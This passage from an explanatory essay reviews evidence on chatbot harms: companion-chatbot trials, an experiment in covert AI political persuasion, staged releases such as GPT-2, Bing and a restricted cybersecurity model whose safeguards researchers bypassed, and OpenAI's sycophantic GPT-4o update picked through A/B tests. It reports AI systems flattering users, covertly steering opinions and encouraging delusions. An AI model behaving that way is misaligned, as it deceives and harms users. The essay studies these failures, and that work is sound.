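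Guingrich and Graziano also found that, within the Replika group, people who began with a stronger wish to connect with others were more likely to see the chatbot as humanlike, for example by attributing consciousness to it. Those who saw it as more humanlike reported a larger, usually positive effect on their relationships. People's loneliness at the start did not predict how humanlike they found the chatbot.

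The paper proposes a causal chain in which a wish for connection leads people to see the chatbot as humanlike, which increases its effect on their social lives. But the trial did not randomise either of the first two steps, and people judged the effect on their social lives themselves. People who saw Replika as more humanlike showed no detectable difference on the separate social health scale. Averaged over the three weeks, people who saw the word games as more humanlike also reported larger social effects from playing them, so some people may just give higher ratings to everything.

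### A year with Character.AI

None of these trials found that a chatbot changed people's loneliness, but the survey in *Living with AI Companions* linked sustained companionship to lower well-being. The researchers surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters and other personas, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. They measured how much people used the chatbots, how far they treated them as companions and how much they disclosed about themselves.

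The paper links the lower well-being to less time with other people, but the researchers asked about in-person contact only in the second survey, so they could not check whether it had fallen since the first. Heavy use at the first survey had no significant direct association with well-being a year later once they accounted for later use. When they replaced later use with simulated values closer to earlier use, the association with well-being weakened.

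The paper's claim that reduced contact with people "mainly" explains the association is also stronger than its numbers support. For intensity of use, the path through in-person contact had a coefficient of -0.02, while the remaining direct association with well-being was -0.06, about three times as large. The claim seems to rest on the remaining association no longer being statistically significant, which does not show that it was zero.

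The survey and the trials do not contradict each other, partly because they studied different amounts of use. In the first survey, the average answer for daily use fell between the 10 to 30 minute and 31 to 60 minute categories, and the top category was more than three hours. The average participant in Fang and colleagues' trial talked to ChatGPT for about two and a half hours over the whole month. The Character.AI users had also sought out the app themselves, while most trial participants used a chatbot because researchers paid them to.

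The associations in the survey are also too small for most trials to detect. Even the experiment with relationship-seeking models, which had more than 2,000 participants, could have missed a harm as small as those the survey suggests, because the uncertainty range for the effect on emotional health ran from 0.05 standard deviations worse to 0.05 better. After a month, people who discussed emotional topics did have worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. But the emotional group was no worse off than people who had only one conversation, while the political group was better off. The emotional conversations may therefore have taken up time that people could have spent on something more helpful, rather than harming anyone.

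### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Studies of persuasion have a similar problem with exposure. In most of them, researchers pay people to discuss a political topic with a chatbot that tries to change their minds. These experiments measure how persuasive such a conversation can be, but not how often people would have one in ordinary use.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built their own chatbot app. They recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota and gave them four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot covertly argued against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever there was a natural opening in the conversation. The other two groups used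 an unmodified chatbot, but at the end, people in one of those groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations on a three-question scale, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. The researchers estimated that in a hypothetical vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the covert version would shift the vote by 1 percentage point and the open one by 21. The uncertainty around the 1-point estimate ranges from a small shift in the wrong direction to a 3.7-point shift in the intended direction.

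Many people never saw the arguments, which might seem to be the main reason for the small effect. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had had a conversation that mentioned basic income. The researchers then added suggested conversation topics and an economic news story to the app for all three groups, but 40% of the covert group still never encountered the subject. The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations, even though the researchers had chosen the topic for its relevance to everyday talk about jobs and money.

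Lack of exposure explains only part of the difference. Assignment to the covert group raised the share of people who received the intended argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing the overall effect by that increase gives an estimate of about 0.07 standard deviations for people who received the argument because of their assignment, still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The covert arguments were also much shorter, with a median of 54 words naming basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

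Some of the remaining difference may come from timing. Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards, but a person in the covert group might have seen the last argument weeks earlier. In a side experiment where people discussed social media with a chatbot that favoured it, the effect fell from 0.168 to 0.101 standard deviations in three weeks. If the effect of the open conversation faded at the same rate, it would still be several times that of the covert arguments.

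The weekly surveys showed no sign that opinions shifted further over time. People whose earlier conversations offered more openings for the subject received more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but they were not affected more. This counts against the idea that small nudges add up, at least when people receive only one or two in eight weeks. It is weaker evidence about a chatbot that slants every answer.

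Although the chatbot was subtle, people in the covert group rated it as slightly more biased and were a little less willing to keep using it. They still sent about as many messages as everyone else, but the researchers were paying them to have at least ten conversations a week, and unpaid customers might have left.

To restrain the chatbot, the researchers told it to raise the subject at most once in a relevant session. They changed only its instructions and did not train the model to be more persuasive. A company less worried about being caught could probably have a larger effect. But opinions about basic income are less settled than those about abortion or immigration, so the effect on a more familiar issue might be even smaller.

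### Who is missing from the results

These studies lost very different shares of their participants:

| Study | Starting group | Length and amount of use | What researchers assigned by chance | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* | 2,028 | 4 weeks, 5 to 10 minutes each weekday | Warmth of the model, topic, memory of earlier chats | 89% |
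| Fang and colleagues | 2,539 | 4 weeks, 5.32 minutes a day on average | Text or voice, type of conversation | 39% |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 | 3 weeks, at least 10 minutes a day | Replika or word games | 85% |
| *Living with AI Companions* | 1,182 | About a year, as much as people liked | Nothing | 37% |
| Velez and colleagues | 3,160 | 8 weeks, at least 10 conversations a week | Covert, open or no persuasion | 81% |

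Random assignment makes groups comparable at the start, but dropout can undo this. If people who disliked the engaging voice quit the MIT trial while people who disliked text stayed, the voice would look better than it was. Even if equal numbers quit each group, the results apply only to people willing to talk to a chatbot and answer questionnaires for a month. This may leave out people who found the chatbot upsetting or dull.

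Velez and colleagues reduced the first problem by assigning people to groups only after they had spent the four weeks getting used to the app. Anyone who lost interest during those weeks left before the comparison began. This made later dropout less of a threat, but also meant everyone in the experiment had already shown that they would use the app regularly.

Most of the people missing from the second Character.AI survey were no longer active on Prolific, where the researchers had recruited them. But heavy users, who are of most concern, were also less likely to return. A person whose use was one standard deviation higher had about 37% lower odds of returning. People with lower well-being were more likely to return, so it is hard to say which way the losses bias the result. The researchers corrected statistically for dropout but acknowledge that this cannot remove all of the bias.

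A month-long trial can also miss a severe harm that affects few people. Suppose that using a chatbot causes a mental health crisis in one user in a thousand. A trial with 981 participants would have more than a one-in-three chance of including no such user. If it did include one, that person would barely change the average. Among hundreds of millions of users, the same rate would mean hundreds of thousands of crises.

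The people at greatest risk may be even rarer in trials than in the population. Researchers in the experiment with relationship-seeking models recruited from the general public and monitored participants' welfare throughout. Guingrich and Graziano planned to compare vulnerable people with others, but they had only 78 Replika users to divide between the two groups. An ethics board is unlikely to let researchers assign a suicidal person to a chatbot designed to create attachment. Researchers would also have to step in if a participant began to deteriorate during a trial, whereas someone using the same chatbot alone at home might keep using it.

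## Staged releases

A trial with a thousand participants can easily miss a harm that affects one user in a thousand. A staged release reaches many more people, and they use the system for their own reasons instead of a researcher's. A mistake in an early stage still affects fewer people than it would after a full launch.

### Four ways to stage a release

Some developers publish smaller, weaker models first. Others give the full model to selected partners, or open a preview to people who sign up. A developer can also use a canary release, which switches a small percentage of users to a new version and gradually raises that percentage.

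| Form | Who goes first | What the developer can watch | The way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller models first | Anyone, but with a weaker model | Public misuse and outside research | Withhold the larger models |
| Selected partners | Organisations the developer has approved | Partners' reports and records of use | End their access |
| Opt-in preview | People who sign up | Complaints, ratings and conversations | Restrict or close the preview |
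| Rising percentage | A small share of ordinary users | Errors, ratings and safety alerts, compared with the old version | Return everyone to the old version |

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety methods, recommends pairing each expansion of a release with automatic acceptance criteria and rollback triggers, such as an alert for leaked data. But a trigger catches only failures that somebody thought to measure. A health chatbot that reassures people who should be in hospital wouldn't crash, and its users might rate it highly, so the company would keep releasing it to more people.

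Research on canary releases concerns software that engineers judge on engagement or system metrics, and few researchers have studied how to apply it to models whose inputs are changing, according to *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026). If a new version of a health chatbot goes from 1% to 10% of users just as flu season begins, a rise in bad answers could come from the new questions or the new model. Comparing both versions over the same days helps separate the two causes.

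A release can be hard to reverse. According to *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026), restoring an old model may also mean restoring the search indexes and data processing it relied on, so developers need a record of everything each version used.

### GPT-2, from the smallest model up

The best-known early example is OpenAI's GPT-2, a model that wrote plausible continuations of whatever text it received. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI released it in four sizes over nine months. The smallest, with 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), came out in February 2019. Versions with 355 million and 774 million followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. OpenAI worried that people would use the larger models to write fake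 news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse, so it was looking mainly for misuse and less for ways the model might fail an ordinary user.

Between stages, OpenAI monitored websites and forums with a history of spreading disinformation. It also gave four research groups access to the larger models. A team at Cornell studied whether people believed GPT-2's writing, and one at the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists could use it. Researchers at the University of Oregon looked for bias, while others at the University of Texas at Austin tested whether software could detect the model's text. In August, OpenAI said that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model could still change its plan to release the full model.

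The monitoring found people discussing misuse in public forums but no direct misuse there. Those discussions had declined by mid-May, and the people involved showed little technical understanding. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring misses the most capable attackers, such as governments, who don't plan attacks on public forums.

The Cornell team found that people judged hand-picked fake news from the 355-million-parameter model credible about 66% of the time. The figure was about 75% for the two larger models, statistically similar to the figure for real *New York Times* articles. A follow-up without hand-picking found a smaller difference in credibility between the two largest models than between the 355-million and 774-million ones. This was useful evidence for the last release decision because it suggested that the full model would add little to what people could already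 do with the previous one.

Other findings were less reassuring. The Middlebury researchers trained GPT-2 further on four collections of extremist writing and found that it could produce text consistent with each ideology. The extra training also made the text harder for an existing detector to recognise as machine-written. OpenAI's simple detector was right 88% of the time on text from the smallest model but only 74% on text from the largest. A better detector reached about 95%, though OpenAI thought a practical one might need 99.9% or more. At 95% accuracy, if the errors fell equally on human and machine writing, a platform that checked a million human-written posts would wrongly flag 50,000.

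Most of these findings came from researchers who had private access, so OpenAI could have obtained them without publishing anything. The public stages made it possible to look for real misuse, though little was found. They also made the release harder to stop. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Solaiman and colleagues concluded that withholding the last model would no longer keep determined people from reproducing its results. The nine months gave researchers time to prepare, but each release left OpenAI less able to prevent misuse.

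### Bing Chat's long conversations

In February 2023, Microsoft opened a limited preview of a chatbot in its Bing search engine. After a week, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* reported testers in more than 169 countries and a 71% thumbs-up share for the AI-powered answers. It also reported that in sessions of 15 or more questions, the chatbot could become repetitive or give responses that were unhelpful or outside its "designed tone". Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* described some replies as rude. Users also reported simpler mistakes, such as wrong financial calculations and confusion about the current year (Fortune, 2023).

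Microsoft offered two explanations. A long session could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes copied the tone of the person talking to it. Both are plausible, but the preview couldn't separate them, because users decided how long to talk. People trying to provoke the chatbot probably had longer conversations than people looking up a train time, so some of the apparent effect of length may have come from differences between the users.

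Within days, a second post in Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* series announced limits of five exchanges per session and 50 per day, which the company soon raised to six and 60. Microsoft justified the first limit partly by noting that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. That figure understates how many conversations were long enough to cause trouble, because the trouble began at 15 questions, or about 30 messages if replies count. It also doesn't measure how often the failure occurred, since many long conversations presumably went well. The limit protected users but also removed a source of evidence, because nobody in the preview could now have the kind of session that had gone wrong.

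The preview clearly helped Microsoft find the problem early. Some testers were unusual users who held two-hour sessions and wrote about them publicly, which made them good at finding this fault. But Microsoft didn't need the public to test a conversation of 15 questions, which an employee could do in an afternoon. It had less reason to test long conversations because it hadn't fully foreseen that people would use a search engine's chatbot for "social entertainment".

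### AI Overviews and the questions nobody had asked

Google had a longer trial of AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear above ordinary search results, and still missed an embarrassing failure. The feature began in 2023 as the Search Generative Experience, which people could try in Search Labs (MacLeod, 2024, *Google rolls out AI overviews for all US users*). In May 2024, a year after the debut (9to5Google, 2024), Google extended it from these volunteers and a test share of its search traffic to everyone who searched in the United States. Search Engine Land's *Google rolls out AI Overviews in US with more countries coming soon* reported that hundreds of millions of people would have the feature within a week.

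People soon began sharing strange answers. One overview, drawing on a discussion forum, suggested using glue to stick cheese to pizza. Another answered the question "How many rocks should I eat?" using a satirical article republished on a geological software company's website. In a post about AI Overviews, Google explained that practically nobody had asked about eating rocks before and that almost no serious page discussed it. Google also warned that many of the screenshots were fake and that some people seemed to be trying to cause errors.

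Before the launch, Google had used red teaming, tested samples of typical queries and tried the feature on a proportion of search traffic. A sample of typical queries will contain few odd ones. Live traffic does contain them, but a bad answer in a test with little publicity reaches one person, who may not report it. After the launch, people were looking for mistakes and sharing them. The general release therefore gave Google more people to report failures and more queries on which the system could fail.

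Google made more than a dozen technical changes, including limits on satire, forum posts that could mislead people, and overviews for nonsensical questions. A red team could have tested the system on satirical sources before the launch, but it would have been much harder to predict which jokes the system would present as fact.

Google also reported finding violations of its content policies on fewer than one in seven million unique queries with an overview. These policies cover potentially harmful or obscene material, and an overview can be wrong without violating them, so the figure isn't an error rate. It also counts each question only once, however many people ask it.

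### How many conversations it takes to see a rare failure

The size of a stage limits how rare a failure it can reveal. Suppose a system fails in a proportion *p* of conversations, and each conversation is independent of the others. The chance that one conversation goes well is 1 − p, so the chance that all *n* go well is (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

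If the health chatbot gives dangerous advice in one conversation in 10,000, a stage with 1,000 conversations has a 9.5% chance of including an example. The chance rises to 63% with 10,000 conversations and to 95% with about 30,000.

The same formula shows what a developer can conclude from a stage with no failures. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives the highest failure rate p that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing none in n conversations. When p is small, this is very close to 3/n. So after 30,000 conversations without a failure, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about one in 10,000. A product with 100 million conversations a day could still produce up to 10,000 failures daily.

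Drug regulators use this "rule of three" for side effects that nobody observed in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also works for subgroups, where the limits are much weaker. If 300 of those 30,000 conversations involved teenagers, the developer could rule out only a failure rate above about one in 100 for that group.

The calculation also assumes that somebody notices every failure. If reviewers or users catch one in ten, the upper limit for the chatbot rises from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. Repeated conversations with the same people add less information than conversations with new people, because a hundred healthy users could have 30,000 conversations without any of them needing urgent care. The limit applies only to people and questions like those in that stage of the release. If violations were as rare as Google's reported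 ceiling of one in seven million, a developer would need to check about 21 million randomly chosen unique queries, without missing any violations, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

Developers can get further if they measure near misses as well as failures. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate each query's probability of producing a bad response, which can be well above zero even if the first response is fine. The highest of these probabilities grow predictably as the number of queries increases. By extending that pattern, the team could forecast risks for up to a thousand times as many queries as it had tested. This reduces the number of people a developer must expose, but it needs a definition of the bad response in advance, and the test queries have to resemble the ones that will come later. A forecast based on ordinary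 searches might not have included anyone asking how many rocks to eat. (Some developers also replay old traffic through a new model before releasing it.)

### Claude Mythos Preview and its public version

The AI company Anthropic had a different reason for releasing Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners. The model was unusually good at finding flaws in software and writing code to exploit them, which is valuable to people who attack computer systems as well as those who defend them. Anthropic already knew about this danger and wanted to limit who could use the model while others prepared.

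The earliest stage was internal. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), staff reviewed the model's behaviour for 24 hours before allowing widespread internal use on 24 February. The model passed, but the company later described problematic actions by early internal versions. Late in its evaluation, it also found oversights that had put it at risk of underestimating what the model could do. A 24-hour review gives staff time to look for obvious problems but leaves little time for rare behaviour to appear.

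On 7 April, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave access to Mythos Preview to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic said it did not plan to make the model generally available. It intended to try new safeguards on a less dangerous model first, and eventually to give everyone access to models of similar ability.

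Anthropic's 22 May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity software vulnerabilities. In a separate scan of open-source software, Anthropic and outside security firms had checked 1,752 of the model's reports of serious flaws. They confirmed that 90.6% were real and 62.4% were serious.

In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier objected that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was withholding details. His first objection fits open-source software, where maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious bugs reported to them. It fits the partners less well, since Mozilla alone had fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox. Anthropic attributed the slow pace partly to overworked maintainers and withheld details because attackers could use them before a patch was ready. That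 is a good reason for secrecy, but it makes the results hard for outsiders to check in the meantime.

In the May update, Anthropic also acknowledged that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for a general release. On 2 June, it extended access to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). A week later it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) remarked on how quickly the company had gone from restricting this kind of model to offering a public version.

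Fable 5 used separate AI systems called classifiers to detect risky requests, mainly in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and passed them to a weaker model. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. It had also paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that would unlock a wide range of harmful behaviour, and they had found none in more than 1,000 hours. The UK AI Security Institute had made some progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic learned a lot about the model's abilities from the months with selected partners, but much less about these safeguards, because the partners were vetted defenders and the public would include people trying to get around the safeguards.

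Three days after the launch, Anthropic took Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, offline. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the US government had restricted foreign access after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed some of the safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. It found that weaker models could do what Fable 5 had done in the Amazon report, which suggests that the immediate danger was small. Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless coding requests.

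Anthropic kept the two-track arrangement. According to its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, only approved organisations can use the latest Mythos model, while the public gets a Fable version of the same model with stronger safeguards.

### When there is no way back

Anthropic could suspend its models because they ran on servers where it could cut off access. OpenAI couldn't do this with GPT-2 because it had published the weights, the file of learned numbers that makes a model work. Anyone who has downloaded that file can remove the model's safeguards, pass it on, or keep using it even after the developer publishes a corrected version.

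A leak can cut a staged release short. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers before releasing the weights. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted version appeared. A developer of downloadable models has to do most of its checking before each release, because it can't undo a release if later monitoring finds a problem. It can only use what it learns in the next stage.

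Withdrawing a model does not undo its effects on people who have already used it, even if the model runs only on the company's own servers. A rollback does not help someone who took bad medical advice days earlier. OpenAI reversed its April 2025 update to GPT-4o within days, for example, but people had already received its flattering answers.

### Early users and slow harms

A release stage can leave out the people most likely to be hurt, even if it includes millions of conversations. People who sign up for a preview tend to be curious about technology and may know its limits better than later users. Partners are even less typical, because the developer chooses them for their skills. Observing a security engineer look for flaws in a browser will reveal little about how a lonely teenager uses a chatbot. Releasing to a random sample of all users avoids much of this problem, although a small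 sample may include few people from any vulnerable group.

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggests asking a neutral board to decide who gets early access. The board could choose a wider range of users than the company would. It could also protect auditors, who might otherwise fear losing access if they published unflattering results. A board would help most with failures that depend on who is using the system, but it would not lengthen a short stage.

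Some harms take weeks or months to develop. People reported a stronger wish for AI companionship after a month with relationship-seeking models, a change that a week-long stage could have missed however many people took part. Only nine weeks passed between the restricted release of Mythos Preview and the general release of Fable 5, and Microsoft published its first lessons from Bing after seven days. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* estimates that substantial research on a system's social effects takes weeks, months and sometimes years. By then the developer may have replaced the model several times, so it can be hard to tell which version caused the harm.

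A developer can partly address this problem by keeping a randomly chosen group on the old version after everyone else has moved to the new one, then comparing the two groups months later. This does little harm if the old version still works well, but is harder to justify if the new one fixes a known danger.

### The dispute over learning from deployment

Companies defend early release by arguing that some failures appear only in real use. Microsoft said its work on Bing "can't be done solely in the lab". Microsoft (2023) called real-world testing critical to the product's success when it widened access in May 2023. Google made a similar point about having millions of people try new searches. Engineers outside these companies agree, at least in part. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* cites an interview study in which practitioners admitted they had "no idea" how models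 would behave until people used them.

Holding a product back also has drawbacks. People who would have benefited have to wait, and a rival may release something similar with less care. The partners in Project Glasswing could start fixing their software only because Anthropic let them use the model.

The objection to staged releases is that users bear the harm while the company learns. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight US states filed separate but coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the main charge is that the company made unfounded claims, especially to parents, that harmful products were safe. The states allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also accuse the company of rushing from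 one model to the next without enough safety testing, and of using sycophancy and imitations of human emotion to keep people engaged and dependent. Florida had sued over similar concerns in June.

These are allegations, and OpenAI says it has built strong protections for younger users. The complaints also don't depend on rejecting staged releases, since a company could test a product on the public, warn people honestly and avoid the main charge. But a warning does little for a child who ignores it, or for someone harmed by a user whom a chatbot encouraged. Volunteers in a medical trial at least agree to take part, and researchers watch them for signs of harm, while most people who receive a new version of a chatbot don't know they are in an early stage of its release.

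The Bing and AI Overviews cases suggest that companies sometimes overstate how much they need the public to find failures. Employees could have held long conversations with Bing, and testers could have tried Google's system on satire. The public was more useful for revealing uses and questions the companies had not anticipated.

How much testing a developer should leave to real users also depends on how harmful the failure is. To have a 95% chance of seeing a rare failure that occurs in a fraction p of conversations, the developer needs about 3/p conversations, in which the failure will happen three times on average. That is acceptable if the failure is a rude reply. If the failure is encouraging someone to attempt suicide, the developer should expect three such conversations before it can be reasonably confident of having seen one.

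## Live A/B tests and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

In a staged release, the start of flu season or the enthusiasm of early users can explain a difference between the two versions. An A/B test rules out both explanations by assigning users to versions at random. In April 2025, OpenAI ran such a test on an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, but did not measure whether the update made the model more sycophantic.

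### How a live test works

Suppose the company with the health chatbot has built a friendlier version. Its software randomly assigns each user to the old or the new version for the whole test. It assigns users instead of individual conversations because someone who switched between versions would carry the effects of one into the other.

The company also has to choose which measure to compare. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are easy to count, but they come only from people who rate replies. In a side-by-side test, the user picks between two replies to the same message. This compares the replies directly, but it doesn't show how people will feel about either version after a month. The return rate covers everyone, including people who never rate a reply, but it doesn't show whether they come back because the chatbot is useful or because they can't stop using it.

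The test should last long enough for the novelty to wear off, as it did with the relationship-seeking models, and the company should fix the length in advance. If it checks the results every day and stops as soon as one version is significantly ahead, it will pick many winners that were ahead only by chance.

Finally, the company needs a launch rule. It might decide to release the friendlier chatbot if the return rate rises by at least one percentage point and dangerous advice doesn't become more common. Engineers call a measure that must not get worse, such as the rate of dangerous advice, a guardrail metric. But a test may find no significant rise in dangerous advice only because it had too few users to detect one.

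### Why small tests miss rare harms

The number of users a test needs depends on how common the outcome is and how small a change the company wants to detect. A standard approximation for the number in each group, or arm, is:

n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the average of the two rates and d is the difference between them. The 16 comes from two conventional choices, a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none and an 80% chance of detecting a real one (the test's power).

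Suppose a new version raises the share of users who become unhealthily attached to the chatbot from 0.15% to 0.20%. The lower figure is realistic, since the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that OpenAI later found possible signs of heightened emotional attachment in 0.15% of users. To detect a difference of 0.05 percentage points around an average of 0.175%, each arm needs about 112,000 people. The company would expect about 168 attached users with the old version and 224 with the new one, so the result depends on 56 extra people.

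An A/B test needs far fewer users to show that a version is popular than to detect a rise in a rare but serious harm. If half of users normally return the next day, a test with 10,000 people per arm has an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 52%. If the new version increased the number of emotionally attached users by a third, the same test would include only about 15 of them in one arm and 20 in the other, and would have about a one-in-eight chance of detecting the difference.

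These figures assume that the company can identify every attached user without mistakes. If its software also wrongly flags one in every hundred unaffected users, each arm needs about 750,000 people.

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so two test groups of 112,000 users each would have been less than 0.05% of them. But a larger test exposes more people to the version that may be worse. A larger test alone would not have helped that spring, since Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress.

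### The candidate called HH

The two main accounts of the April update are OpenAI's own, published on 2 May 2025, and the Times investigation, published that November. The Times interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, some of them anonymously. The accounts agree on most events, but the employees gave more detail about the live test and what the company's testers had noticed.

OpenAI's models learn partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. For the April 2025 update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also made changes intended to improve the model's use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward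 signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) suspects that OpenAI trained a separate model to predict users' ratings, and argues that reinforcement learning favours whichever reward is easiest to raise. He also quotes the AI researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. Every thumbs rating in ChatGPT comes from the user who wrote the prompt.

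According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers made many versions of the update, picked a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety, and tested these on some users. Four employees said that one version, called HH by the company, stood out because users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. In a vaguer account, OpenAI reported that its offline evaluations generally looked good and that the "small number of users" in the A/B tests seemed to like the model, but it did not give the size or length of the tests.

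Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told the Times that OpenAI had hired an audience measurement firm in early 2023, which was "controversial at the time" because some colleagues didn't see why usage mattered. By April 2025, the share of people returning to ChatGPT each day or week had become an important measure at the company. Lambert, however, heard from people who train models' behaviour at several AI companies that retention "isn't remotely on their radar". He considers the update an error in training and evaluation, not an attempt to hook users.

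Both accounts can be right. If a company builds several candidate versions and favours the one that brings the most people back, it selects for whatever has that effect, even if nobody who trained them was aiming for it.

OpenAI's Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, also tried HH. A member told the Times that the team thought HH felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

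OpenAI describes a weaker warning. It said that some expert testers had felt the model was "slightly off", but that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Both accounts could be literally true if the team discussed sycophancy on Slack but never recorded it as a formal finding. The difference still matters for judging the decision, because it is easier to see why managers would overrule a vague unease than a warning about sycophancy, which OpenAI had recently listed as something ChatGPT should avoid.

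OpenAI launched HH because of the positive signals from users, and later admitted that this was "the wrong call". Lambert is fairly sympathetic, because AI researchers learn to trust measurements over gut feelings. But the measurements were consistent with the testers' view. The A/B test suggested that people liked HH and the testers thought it flattered people, both of which one would expect if users enjoyed the model's flattery.

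A fairly small test would have been enough to measure sycophancy directly because, unlike emotional dependence, it can affect many replies. If HH had raised the share of sycophantic replies from a hypothetical 5% to 10%, the formula gives a required sample of only about 450 replies from each version, all from different users. Anthropic had already developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022. OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but had not made that research part of its launch checks. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* contrasts the lack of a sycophancy test with OpenAI's public promise of "rigorous measurement".

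### Complaints and the rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on 24 April and finished the next day. Its *Model Release Notes* described the updated model as more proactive and "better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes". Users complained almost immediately that it praised them excessively. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential.

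The complaints don't prove that the A/B test was wrong about the average user. Hill and Valentino-DeVries attribute them to OpenAI's "most vocal users", who may differ from people who quietly enjoyed the compliments. The public launch also let people compare conversations. During the A/B test, a user whom ChatGPT called a genius had no easy way to find out that it was telling other people the same thing.

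By Sunday, OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. That night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation) to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Several teams met that day to look for the cause, and concluded that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked.

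The previous version, which employees called GG, had come out on 27 March. OpenAI's post said it had "more balanced responses". But Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. The Times reports that OpenAI did not want to go back further because it would have lost GG's gains in maths, science and coding. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) later disclosed that OpenAI had also adjusted the system prompt of the model that stayed in production, which suggests that the company did not think the rollback was enough.

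The return to GG also shows a limit of A/B tests, which compare a new version only with the current one. If the current version already flatters people too much, an equally flattering new version will pass. A company can avoid this by also setting an absolute limit, such as a maximum share of sycophantic replies.

GPT-4o remained the default until OpenAI released GPT-5 in August. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. The cases do not show how many crises the chatbot caused, because reporters found them one by one and had no comparison group. HH was available to everyone for only a few days, so it probably had little to do with most of these cases. Versions that stayed in use for months are a more plausible concern.

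### What OpenAI promised

In its 2 May post, OpenAI committed to treating problems such as hallucination, deception, unreliability and poor personality as reasons to block a launch, based on imperfect measurements or testers' judgements if necessary, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also planned to:

- give more weight to spot checks and interactive testing;
- add sycophancy to its pre-launch evaluations, and improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests;
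- sometimes hold an opt-in "alpha" phase, in which interested users try a model and comment on it before launch;
- announce even subtle updates, and explain their known limitations.

OpenAI improved its measurement of sycophancy for GPT-5, scoring it both offline and in early A/B tests. The offline score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o model to 0.052 for GPT-5's main chat model (lower is better). In a random sample of replies from the A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

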